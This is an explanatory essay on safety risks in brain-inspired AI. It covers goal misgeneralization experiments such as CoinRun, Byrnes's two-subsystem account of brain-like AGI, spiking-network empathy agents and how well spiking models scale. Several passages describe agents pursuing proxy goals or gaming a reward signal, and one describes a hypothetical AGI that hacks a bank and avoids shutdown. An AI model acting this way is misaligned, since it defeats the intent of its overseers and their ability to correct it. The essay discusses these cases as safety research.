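Training can produce the wrong goal in two ways. Engineers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for every gram of dirt it picks up could score well by emptying its bin on the floor and picking the dirt up again. Or engineers may reward the right thing, but the robot learns a different goal that would have earned the same reward in every training situation, which is called goal misgeneralization. Copying a brain's hardware or learning rule solves neither problem. Copying the circuits that make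 people care about each other might help, but nobody knows in detail how those circuits work.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate the problem experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A conventional deep-learning network received the screen image and chose the moves. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

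The team then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had always earned the same reward as fetching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Three other games gave similar results:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in random places | Ran to the end |
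| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in random places | Went to the corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the maze with shapes, training never showed whether colour or shape mattered, so both choices fit what the agent had experienced. In the game with chests, keys had been scarce during training and collecting them was nearly always useful, so the agent kept collecting them when it needed only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys displayed in a corner of the screen.

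In CoinRun, the agent went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. The cheese maze needed more variety in training. The agent still used location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere within quite a large region around the corner.

To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test. An agent's path τ shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and

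p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent is the probability that something pursuing one of a range of possible goals would take that path, and p_device is the probability that a set of fixed responses with no goal would produce it. In a check on artificial paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 7% to one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so people would still have to judge from a real robot's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal.

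The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimate was high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the team made the end wall passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 trials, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals. Darwin X also had separate areas for predicting value and for choosing movements, so an inspector who read only its value signal could have been wrong about where the robot was heading.

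### What later experiments added

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent that trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level learned to fetch them from anywhere in a level.

Testers can easily overestimate how well an agent is doing in this game. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that ignored the coin got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin was often on its route. The standard trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which it could have achieved just by avoiding monsters and lava. Without that comparison, a tester who saw a 59% success rate might have concluded that the agent had partly learned the right goal.

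*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest regret instead of maximising their average reward. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earned in a level and the most it could have earned there. If one level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. But the agent's regret is greatest in that level, so minimising the largest regret requires correcting its behaviour there. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training maximises average reward, but not when it minimises the largest regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires. The approach also needs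 the set of possible training levels to include some in which the two goals differ.

Another idea is to let the agent ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a CoinRun agent tries to recognise unfamiliar situations and hands control to an expert when it finds one. This depends on the agent detecting what has changed, which is difficult when only the coin has moved, particularly if the agent's network has learned to ignore coins.

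*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate estimate of what is rewarding. If that estimate is biased, a more accurate model of the world helps the agent reach the wrong goal more efficiently. This also applies to brain-inspired planners, such as the hippocampal model that predicts which place cells each movement would activate.

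Some planners have a check that can reject bad targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an estimator that predicts whether the agent could reach a proposed target, and the paper argues that this reduces goal misgeneralization as well as incompetence. The estimator should help when the wrong target is impossible to reach. But the kitchen robot that carries cups to the window can reach the window, so the estimator would not reject its plan.

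### The same mistake with a brain-like learning rule

A small calculation shows that the fault doesn't lie in deep learning, even though all of these agents used conventional networks. The calculation uses the three-factor rule, in which each weight changes by the learning rate times the reward times the recent joint activity of the two neurons it connects.

Suppose a robot has one neuron that responds to a target and another that responds to the target's usual location. Both connect to a neuron that makes the robot approach. The target neuron's activity is 1, the location neuron's is 1.5 because the location is easier to detect, and the approach neuron's is 1. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. In each of 10 trials, the target is in its usual place and the robot earns a reward of 1. The weight from the target neuron rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 per trial, and the weight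 from the location neuron rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.15.

| | Target | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weight after 10 trials | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull in a test (weight × activity) | 1.0 | 2.25 |

If an engineer now moves the target, the location pulls more than twice as hard and the robot goes to the empty spot.

Gradient descent gives the same result. A conventional unit receives the same two inputs, also starts with weights of zero, and trains until its output is 1 whenever both cues are present. Each step changes the two weights in proportion to their inputs, so they end at about 0.31 and 0.46. The pulls are then 0.31 and 0.69, so the location's pull is again 2.25 times the other cue's. This happens because the location is the stronger input and the training never showed which cue mattered. The calculation is the same whether or not the units spike, and on any kind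 of chip.

The learning rule affects how easily people can correct the mistake. If each visit to the empty spot brings a punishment of −1 while only the location neuron is active, the location's weight falls by 0.15 per visit. After six visits, the weight is 0.6 and the location's pull is 0.9, so the robot goes to the target. But if the empty spot brings no reward, the basic three-factor rule changes nothing, and the robot will keep going there. A rule that compares the reward with a prediction would avoid this, because it would weaken the connection when the reward was lower than predicted.

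A brain-inspired design can also change which wrong goal a robot learns. An event camera doesn't record colour, so a robot that used one in the maze with shapes might have followed the line's shape instead of its colour. Whether that would be better or worse depends on which of the two the engineers cared about.

Whether a behavior counts as a mistake also depends on what the engineers intended. Edelman's team considered it a success that Darwin X kept searching where the hidden platform had been, because they wanted the robot to remember a place. The agent in the cheese maze did much the same thing, but this counted as a mistake because its trainers had wanted it to find cheese.

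### Byrnes's two subsystems

A more ambitious brain-inspired system would learn from a built-in reward throughout its life, so its goals would depend heavily on that reward. Steven Byrnes has developed the most detailed account of this for brain-like AGI, artificial general intelligence that uses the main learning and decision principles of the human brain, on any hardware. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* revised in January 2026.

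The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Byrnes argues that it starts life with random settings, so its first outputs are useless. The innate steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards that direct the learning, much as Darwin VII's four-unit value system and fixed taste wiring did. The steering subsystem can also act alone when one mistake would be fatal. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects a growing dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, and makes them run, without any learning.

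On this view, people and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms in their cortex but end up with different goals because their steering subsystems reward different things. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards buried nuts.

The steering subsystem can't directly use the concepts that the learning subsystem acquires. As an animal grows up, some group of its cortical neurons may come to represent birds, but its genes can't specify in advance which group, so the brainstem had to evolve its own, cruder way of detecting them. Engineers would face the same difficulty if they wanted to reward a robot whenever people around it were better off. The robot's concept of "better off" would be somewhere among millions of unlabelled connections, and in a different place in each robot. Edelman's seven Darwin VII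 robots already differed in this way for concepts as simple as stripes.

Byrnes has several reasons for thinking that even high-minded goals come from the steering subsystem. One reason, given in *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, is that a learning algorithm doesn't develop goals without a reward. If engineers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, it would make random moves forever. Another reason is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as others control aggression.

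Byrnes notes that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would deny that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into it. If they are right, some of what makes people sociable may be in the cortex, which Byrnes expects engineers to copy first. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk by a writer who has worked on similar ideas since 2016, calls Byrnes's work "a remarkable synthesis".

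### Why Byrnes expects nonhuman motives

Engineers who copied the learning subsystem would still have to give it a reward. Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Would engineers include it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps a drive to pay attention to people and language | Yes |
| B: the rest of the human set | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, disgust | No |
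| C: anything else | A drive to increase a bank balance or to invent a better solar cell | Yes |

Byrnes expects engineers to skip category B because they don't need it and don't know how to build it. Part of the evidence that they don't need it is that high-functioning sociopaths can master science and carry out elaborate plans, although they seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. They can also correctly answer questions about what is ethical, but the answers don't move them.

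Category C is easy to build and works well at first. A program rewarded when a bank balance rises will make money in ordinary ways while its abilities are limited. Once it is capable enough, it may also borrow money or hack into the bank. It would also have reasons to avoid being switched off, since almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if it keeps running. Byrnes therefore expects "radically nonhuman (and dangerous) motivations" unless people work to prevent them.

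Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta, divides the brain in a similar way but reaches the opposite conclusion. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that a cortex, like a map on a table, has no goals, so copying it is safe, and that humanity's troublesome drives come from older parts of the brain that nobody plans to copy. Byrnes replies that a cortex alone would do nothing useful, so engineers will have to attach some source of motivation, and the danger depends on what they attach. This seems right, since even the simple robots described so far needed a reward for keeping a pole upright or finding a platform.

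Those robots also support Byrnes's prediction about what engineers choose. Their engineers nearly always picked a reward that suited the task, such as keeping a pole upright, rather than one based on animal drives. This doesn't make the robots dangerous, because they can't do much else. The same practice might be dangerous with a far more capable learner, but these robots provide no evidence about that.

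Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be harder to align than today's language models, because those models get most of their abilities from imitating human writing, which also gives them fairly human ways of following instructions. A system that gets its abilities by pursuing reward would lack that advantage. A similar contrast exists among robots, since many vision-language-action models learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. The contrast shrinks as developers add more reinforcement learning. The CoinRun agents show that deep learning systems trained only on rewards can also learn the wrong goals.

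### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

*Two paths forward*, another chapter of the series, describes two ways to avoid this outcome. In the first, controlled AGI, engineers decide what the system should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and use the reward, interpretability tools and other methods to give it that aim. In the second, social-instinct AGI, they work out how the human steering subsystem produces compassion and fairness, and build the same drives into the machine. They would presumably leave out or weaken other drives, such as rage and the lust for power. They would not choose each of the machine's goals, so their confidence would come from knowing how those goals develop.

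Byrnes recommends working on both controlled general intelligence and general intelligence with social instincts, since they can share methods, but is somewhat more optimistic that the second is feasible. Social instincts can produce decent behaviour in people at least some of the time, but there is no natural example of a controlled general intelligence.

Controlled AGI also depends on reading or shaping goals in a system that keeps learning. Byrnes doubts that interpretability can help much with this, because a brain-like system might have millions of learned concepts that would keep changing after people had examined them. A good reward isn't enough either, because goal misgeneralization could still occur, as *Reward Function Design* points out.

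Giving a machine human social instincts wouldn't make it like a person in every respect, so people couldn't simply predict its behaviour from human behaviour. It probably won't grow up with a human body, engineers will probably copy the instincts imperfectly, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a person. Its makers would therefore need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce morality, which neuroscience doesn't have. Competition could also favour companies whose machines were more selfish.

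A good upbringing wouldn't make up for missing instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees lovingly at home, and the animals have sometimes caused terrible injuries. Byrnes adds that a machine that keeps learning would gradually adapt to the real world, so its early training might matter less than its built-in drives. Early training would still matter if the machine took irreversible actions soon afterwards, or changed its own code so that its early goals became permanent.

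### The case for human-like machines

David Jilk and co-authors took a more hopeful view in 2017. They argued that it is appropriate, and even crucial, to predict what a "neuromorphic" AGI will do by imagining a person in its place, although AI researchers often warn against reasoning about machines this way. They used the term for a system that imitates the essential computations of human thought, so a robot that only has a neuromorphic chip would not qualify.

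They also suggested that drives which encourage social interaction may be essential for developing intelligence. This is their main disagreement with Byrnes. If they are right, engineers who want a capable brain-like machine will have to give it social drives, which will also make it somewhat safer, whereas if Byrnes is right, engineers can leave those drives out and still get a capable machine.

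Sociopaths are evidence for Byrnes's view, but not conclusive, because they grew up among people with normal instincts who talked to them and taught them. Byrnes also concedes that sociopaths have some social instincts, and that a general intelligence may need a drive to pay attention to people. But such a drive could be necessary for intelligence without making a machine care about people, since a con artist also has to study people closely.

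The two sides partly agree. Byrnes calls the 2017 paper "generally quite reasonable" and notes that it proposes installing human social instincts before raising the machine in a loving family. Jilk's later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, goes further and proposes machines that are "neuromorphic throughout", with an upbringing much like a child's. But one of the 2017 paper's co-authors has since decided that the approach is inadequate. Social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people who have them have still taken part in slavery and genocide.

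*Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of AGI should draw much more on animals and people, the only existing examples of general intelligence. Following this advice means including the animals and people that do harm, and expecting a human-like machine to be only as safe as a very powerful person would be.

A more cautious option is to copy only selected properties of the brain. The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, evaluates several such proposals separately, including imitating how brains represent what they sense and training AI systems on brain recordings. An engineer could imitate the brain's sensory representations to make a robot's vision more reliable without giving the robot human ambitions. However, a property that makes people safer may depend on the rest of the brain, so researchers would have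 to test whether it still works in a machine.

### Spiking agents that respond to distress

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone furthest in trying to build a social instinct into spiking networks. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) describes an early model that predicts when another agent in a grid world is about to make a dangerous mistake and intervenes. Later models add something closer to shared feeling.

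Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model*, gave an agent artificial pain. The agent predicts where each move will take it. After it hits a dangerous object, its controls malfunction, so that a command to go right moves it left. The resulting prediction error activates a group of "pain" neurons, and the agent turns red. Because it perceives its own colour, the connections between its neurons for red and for pain grow stronger. When it later sees another agent turn red, its own pain neurons fire. It then learns by trial and error to press a switch that lets the other agent escape. The other agent turns green, and the first agent's "pain" ends. The experiments included no agent without empathy for comparison.

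Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, added such controls and made helping costly. Agent A earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step. If agent B turns red, A can make a detour to rescue it. A's negative-emotion neurons suppress a group of simulated dopamine neurons, and the reward for A's actions is:

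R = R_task + 30 × (S − P)

Here R_task is the reward from A's own task, S is the current firing rate of the dopamine neurons and P is a running prediction of that rate. When B turns green, A's emotion neurons stop firing, S rises above P and A receives a reward. The team chose the factor of 30, which allows relief to outweigh the 10 points for the task.

The team also turned empathy down by inhibiting the emotion neurons. At 95% of full activity, A helped in all 10 episodes after training. At 70% it helped in 5 to 9, at 45% in 3 to 6, and at 10% in none. This pattern follows directly from the formula, because less activity means a smaller reward for helping, though Zhao and colleagues point out that people with more empathy also tend to be more altruistic. A started to help once relief made up more than 47.3% of the combined rewards, which means about 9 points for relief when the task is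 worth 10.

In a second experiment, three agents shared a field with 10 snowdrifts. Clearing one gave every agent 6 points but cost the agent that did the work 4, so each did best if the others did the clearing. The baselines were a deep Q-network and three methods designed to make agents more considerate:

| Agents | Average number of snowdrifts cleared |
|---|---|
| Spiking, full empathy | 8.5 |
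| Deep learning, rewards shared among agents | 6.71 |
| Deep learning, penalty for unequal rewards | 6.2 |
| Deep Q-network that imagines itself in the other's place | 4.59 |
| Ordinary deep Q-network | 4.28 |
| Spiking, no empathy | 0.29 |

The spiking agents did best with empathy and by far the worst without it, so the benefit came from the extra reward rather than the spikes. A fairer comparison would have given the deep Q-network the same reward for relieving distress.

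Experiments without spiking networks suggest the same thing. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), simple agents shared food reliably only when a partner's hunger directly affected their own internal state; seeing that the partner was hungry wasn't enough. This supports Byrnes's claim that a machine can know about suffering without any motive to relieve it. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) looks in conventional networks for patterns like those of mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same.

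### Concern for others or for a red light

Testing whether such an agent is concerned about others requires separating the signal of distress from the distress itself. Zhao and colleagues ran half of this test, giving the signal without the distress. They programmed agent B to turn red half the time when it was safe. Over 10 trials, agent A made 124 genuine rescues and 63 needless ones, and reached its own goal in only 4 trials. The team then had A check whether B's surroundings contained anything that had hurt A before. The needless rescues stopped, and A reached its goal every time. They acknowledge that this worked because the deception was easy to detect.

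The other half of the test would be to injure B while it stays green. The basic model's emotion neurons respond only to B's colour, so A would presumably carry on with its own task. A tester could also give A a second way to end the signal, such as a curtain that hides B or a pot of green paint. The formula rewards A whenever its emotion neurons stop firing, so if the curtain were closer than the rescue switch, A should learn to use the curtain. In the published experiment, only a rescue could turn B green, so helping B and getting rid of the red light always happened together. CoinRun had the same flaw, because getting the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together in training.

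Being fooled by a signal doesn't prove a lack of concern, since people also rely on signals and sometimes give money to beggars who are only pretending to be poor. But most people would still want to help an injured friend who hid the pain, and wouldn't think they had helped by closing a curtain to block their view of the friend. These experiments don't show that the agents have a goal of that kind. The agents are rewarded for ending one signal that their designers chose, which produces helpful behaviour in a simple enough world.

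The group's robot demonstration is simpler still. An experimenter bent the arm of a small humanoid Nao robot, which learned to associate the movement with pain. When someone then bent a second robot's arm, the first called out "Stop it!" The team had fed the second robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's network, so the first robot did not need to recognise the injury by sight. This avoids the hardest part of recognising distress in a person.

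### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to directly compare spiking and conventional agents on goal misgeneralization. The closest is in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), where researchers trained an agent to consider how its actions would affect others. They then replaced its conventional units with leaky spiking neurons, kept the same layout and retrained it with surrogate gradients. The spiking version also performed well, which the paper calls a natural outcome because the method doesn't depend on the type of network. But the researchers didn't test what either version would do if a misleading cue conflicted with the real goal.

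A proper comparison would not be difficult. The cheese maze is a good choice because it is simpler than CoinRun, so networks that learn by local plasticity have a better chance of mastering it. The experiment could go like this:

1. Build four kinds of agent with the same layout: spiking and conventional networks trained by gradient descent, and spiking and conventional networks trained by a three-factor rule.
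2. Train at least 20 of each kind from different random starting weights, with the cheese always in the top right corner, until all four kinds solve the training mazes equally well.
3. Move the cheese to places that aren't on the way to the corner, so that an agent can't reach it by accident.
4. Count how often each agent goes to the cheese, how often it goes to the corner, and how often it gets stuck.
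5. Repeat the training with the cheese in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the mazes, and find out how much variety each kind of agent needs.

If the two spiking groups went to the corner less often than the conventional ones, spikes would have a safety advantage. If the groups differed only by learning rule, the advantage would come from the rule, which engineers could use on any chip. The worked example suggests that all four groups would mostly go to the corner if the cheese had always been there in training.

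Testing the agent with learning switched on would also be useful, since many brain-inspired robots are meant to work that way. If cheese still earned a reward, an agent that kept learning might correct its mistake after finding the cheese a few times by luck, while one that had stopped learning would keep going to the corner. But if the engineers had chosen the wrong reward, continued learning would be a disadvantage, because it would give the agent more time to find ways of exploiting that reward.

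## How plausible brain-inspired robotics is as a route to capable AI

How much these risks matter depends partly on how capable brain-inspired robots could become. The ones built so far balance poles, find hidden platforms and tell wood from plastic. For their successors to rival the most capable AI systems, the method would have to keep improving as engineers scaled it up, have some advantage that couldn't simply be added to deep learning, attract enough money and data, and arrive before deep learning made it unnecessary. If each of these four conditions had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%.

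Those odds are only illustrative. The real odds depend on which similarity to the brain people mean, because spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and brain-like learning algorithms face obstacles at different points.

### How spiking networks scale

Small spiking controllers have sometimes matched conventional ones, as on the simulated six-joint arm described earlier. The spiking networks used in robots are too small to show how well larger ones would work, so the best evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict the next word or part of a word.

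Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, compared three kinds of language model: a standard transformer; RWKV, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word; and a version of RWKV with leaky spiking neurons, trained with surrogate gradients. All three learned from the same collection of text. For each amount of computation, the researchers tried several sizes of network and estimated the lowest loss that each kind could reach. Loss measures prediction error, and a loss of L means that the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely words.

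| Operations used in training | Transformer | Conventional RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Extra loss from spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

With the most training computation, the spiking network's uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to choosing among about 21 equally likely words, compared with about 14 for the transformer. The spiking network did slightly worse than a transformer trained with a tenth of the computation. Some of that gap comes from the RWKV architecture rather than the spikes, but a conventional RWKV network also did better than the spiking one with less than a third of the computation.

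The trend is more encouraging, because the extra loss from spiking fell by a third over the range, or by about 0.075 for every tenfold increase in computation. If it kept falling at that rate, it would disappear at around 10²² operations, a thousand times the largest budget in the comparison, but the curve could easily flatten before then. Saunders and colleagues also trained one spiking model with 10²⁰ operations, and its loss was close to their prediction. But they didn't train a conventional network with that much computation, so nobody knows whether the gap had narrowed further.

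The share of neurons firing in the spiking networks also rose towards 36% during training, which would reduce the energy a neuromorphic chip could save.

Other spiking language models also improve with size and data, though from a low starting point. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), increasing a model from 0.4 billion to 1 billion weights raised its score on question-answering tasks only from 28.4% to 29.0%. Training the larger model on five times as much text raised the score to 31.9%. In *BiSpikCLM* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion weights was trained to imitate a conventional language model, and its average accuracy rose by about 3% when its training text increased from 10 billion to 25 billion word pieces.

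### Large spiking models that began as conventional ones

The largest spiking language models start from a trained deep-learning network, which takes less computation than training from scratch. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, into two brain-inspired models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The team, based mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, trained the models on hundreds of graphics processors from the Chinese company MetaX.

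The smaller model scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2 for the original. The larger one has more than ten times as many weights in total as the original, but it scored 73.6, slightly below the 75.3 the original got under the same test conditions. These scores come from running the models with ordinary decimal arithmetic rather than spikes.

The team's neurons are much simpler than the leaky ones described earlier. They have no leak, and they convert each activation into a whole number of spikes in a single step. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain this choice in the successor paper, *SpikingBrain2.0*. They call conventional spiking neurons "poorly suited to large-scale training", because graphics processors work best when they do many calculations at once, and a neuron whose state depends on its own previous state has to be calculated one step at a time.

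SpikingBrain2.0 has 5 billion weights and comes from Qwen3-4B, a newer Alibaba model. The conversion took less than 7,000 hours of graphics-processor time, including the version that handles images, which makes this a cheap way to get a capable spiking model. Each row below compares it with the corresponding version of Qwen3:

| Test | SpikingBrain2.0 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.0 | 73.1 |
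| Difficult mixed reasoning (BBH) | 65.9 | 62.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Finding information in long texts (RULER) | 50.9 | 62.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 33.3, or 46.7 after further training | 76.7 |
| Questions about images (MMStar) | 55.4 | 64.4 |

The model keeps most of the original's everyday ability but loses a lot on the hardest problems. Its AIME score rose with further training, in which it learned from a version of Qwen3 that was better at mathematics. Engineers can evidently transfer much of what a deep-learning network has learned into a spiking one, but spiking models made this way will usually trail the models they copy. Copying may also get harder as models get larger. In *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), converted models matched 88.3% of the original's output at the smallest size and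 only 71.8% at the largest.

Spikes account for little of the most striking reported speedups. By the team's estimate, the first SpikingBrain began answering a prompt of 4 million word pieces more than 100 times faster than the original model would have. This gain comes from replacing the part of a transformer that compares every word with every earlier one. Other developers already do this in large models that don't spike, as Pan and colleagues point out. The spikes brought a smaller gain, cutting power in a simulated chip by a little under half compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

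The version that handles images may matter more for robots because it could become the starting point for a spiking vision-language-action model, which nobody seems to have built yet. Networks that learn only by local plasticity have not achieved comparable results at this scale.

### Whether energy gives brain-inspired robots an advantage

Low power use is the best-known reason to expect robots to become more brain-like. Alois Knoll, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich who worked on the Human Brain Project, made this argument at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. According to Leiphone's *WRC2026*, he asked whether there would be enough electricity to keep computing the way we do today if the world had between 1 and 10 billion humanoids that relied heavily on AI.

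If each robot's computer used 100 watts day and night, the computers in a billion robots would need about 880 terawatt-hours a year, or about 3% of the roughly 30,000 that the world generates. Ten billion would need nearly 30%, which would be a serious burden, but nobody is close to building that many. One of the more ambitious plans, from the Japanese company Noetra with government backing, is for more than 10 million humanoids by 2040, according to Tom's Guide. Their computers would need about 0.03% of today's supply.

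The usual reply to the energy argument compares the cost of electricity with a worker's wage. A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's 20 watts to do the same thinking would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is less than the minimum wage in rich countries, so a company would buy the machine anyway.

The point is stronger for existing humanoids, because their computers use far less than 20 kilowatts. The German company Neura Robotics sells its full-size humanoid for 60,000 to 98,000 euros, according to IIoT World's *Neura Robotics CEO* (2026). If the robot worked 6,000 hours a year for five years, the purchase price alone would come to 2 to 3.30 euros an hour. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 100 watts of computation would add 1 cent an hour.

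This reply works less well for a robot that has to carry its own battery. However cheap the electricity was, a 20-kilowatt computer would be useless in a humanoid because it would drain the battery in minutes and give off far too much heat. At realistic power levels, a more efficient chip has a more modest benefit. If a robot's motors use 300 watts and its computer uses 100, a chip that needed almost no power would extend a six-hour shift to eight hours. That would be useful, but Neura's robot already runs for six to eight hours and has a swappable battery. The case for low-power chips is stronger in small drones and sensors, where even a little extra battery weight matters.

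Deep learning can also gain much of the advantage of neuromorphic hardware, because many of the hardware ideas work without spikes. In July 2026, researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a chip that stores data and computes in the same memory. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, explains that the comparison measured speed at reconstructing the folded surface of a brain from medical data, so it isn't evidence about robots or general intelligence. The chip shows that an artificial neural network can benefit from combining memory and computation. Such improvements make neuromorphic hardware more useful, but they also give people less reason to abandon deep learning.

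The other possible advantage is learning on the job. Xu Ningyi, who runs a chip company and spoke on Knoll's panel, argued that robots will need to keep adapting after they leave the factory, since even two robots of the same model have slightly different joints and an error of a millimetre can matter. But Xu proposed compressing a large model, fitting it to a particular job and using reinforcement learning in the field, all of which engineers can do with deep learning. Local plasticity might eventually let robots adapt using less power, which would improve their efficiency more than their ability.

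### The robots that deep learning already controls

A brain-inspired controller would also have to compete with robots that companies already sell. Neura's humanoids run on an Nvidia processor and Nvidia's vision-language-action model, GR00T. ntv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026) reports that carmakers and logistics companies are testing humanoids in their plants, and that others are testing them in homes. IIoT World mentions the first measurable production results from humanoids at BMW. Xu told the panel that robots connected with the company's work had begun operating in some factories with fairly predictable layouts and tasks.

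None of this amounts to general competence. Li Zhaoshi, who heads AI research at MetaX, expects large-scale use in such factories in three to five years. He expects it to take five to eight years in homes and services, because homes produce more unusual situations and harder safety questions. Neura's chief executive, David Reger, told Tom's Guide that robots would take over physical work in two to five years, but he has a commercial interest in that forecast because his company sells robots. Whether AI-powered robots can live up to their promise "remains unclear", according to The Star's *In the AI 'Robogym', machines train to be more like humans* (2026).

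Deep learning could therefore still disappoint in robotics, but robots that use it are now collecting experience in real workplaces. The most complete spiking robot described here is a drone that flies in the direction a person chooses.

### China's embodied AI programme

China is the most likely source of large-scale funding for a different route. Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, describe what its government and institutes are doing. The studies are mostly about embodied AI, meaning AI that learns or acts through a body in the real world or a simulation, though people sometimes read them as evidence of a big neuromorphic programme. An embodied system doesn't have to resemble a brain. For example, ordinary deep learning controls a humanoid running GR00T. Neuromorphic chips can also be used without a body, such as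 to sort pictures in a data centre.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In 2021, the Institute of Automation, the telecoms company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into Wuhan's industries and work towards AGI. The main computing centre reached 400 petaflops, or 400 million billion operations a second, in 2024. It hosts Zidong Taichu, a generative model for text, images and other data with a claimed 100 billion weights.

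In 2022 Peking University researchers set up a second institute in Wuhan to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, favours "small data, big tasks" over training on ever more text. The developers want AI agents to learn from the simulation while the authorities use it to forecast the effects of policies and monitor people's movements. The developers also plan to give the system values that would direct its exploration, and Hannas and colleagues expect those values to serve the Communist Party's priorities. The idea partly resembles Edelman's value systems, but nothing in the study indicates that the simulator uses spiking neurons or a model of brain anatomy.

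The study mentions that China also supports neuroscience-based routes to AGI, and that two brain-science centres are in the same zone as the AI institutes. Their proximity is weak evidence of a joint programme. SpikingBrain is a better example of China's interest, since the Institute of Automation, which helped develop Zidong Taichu, also produced it.

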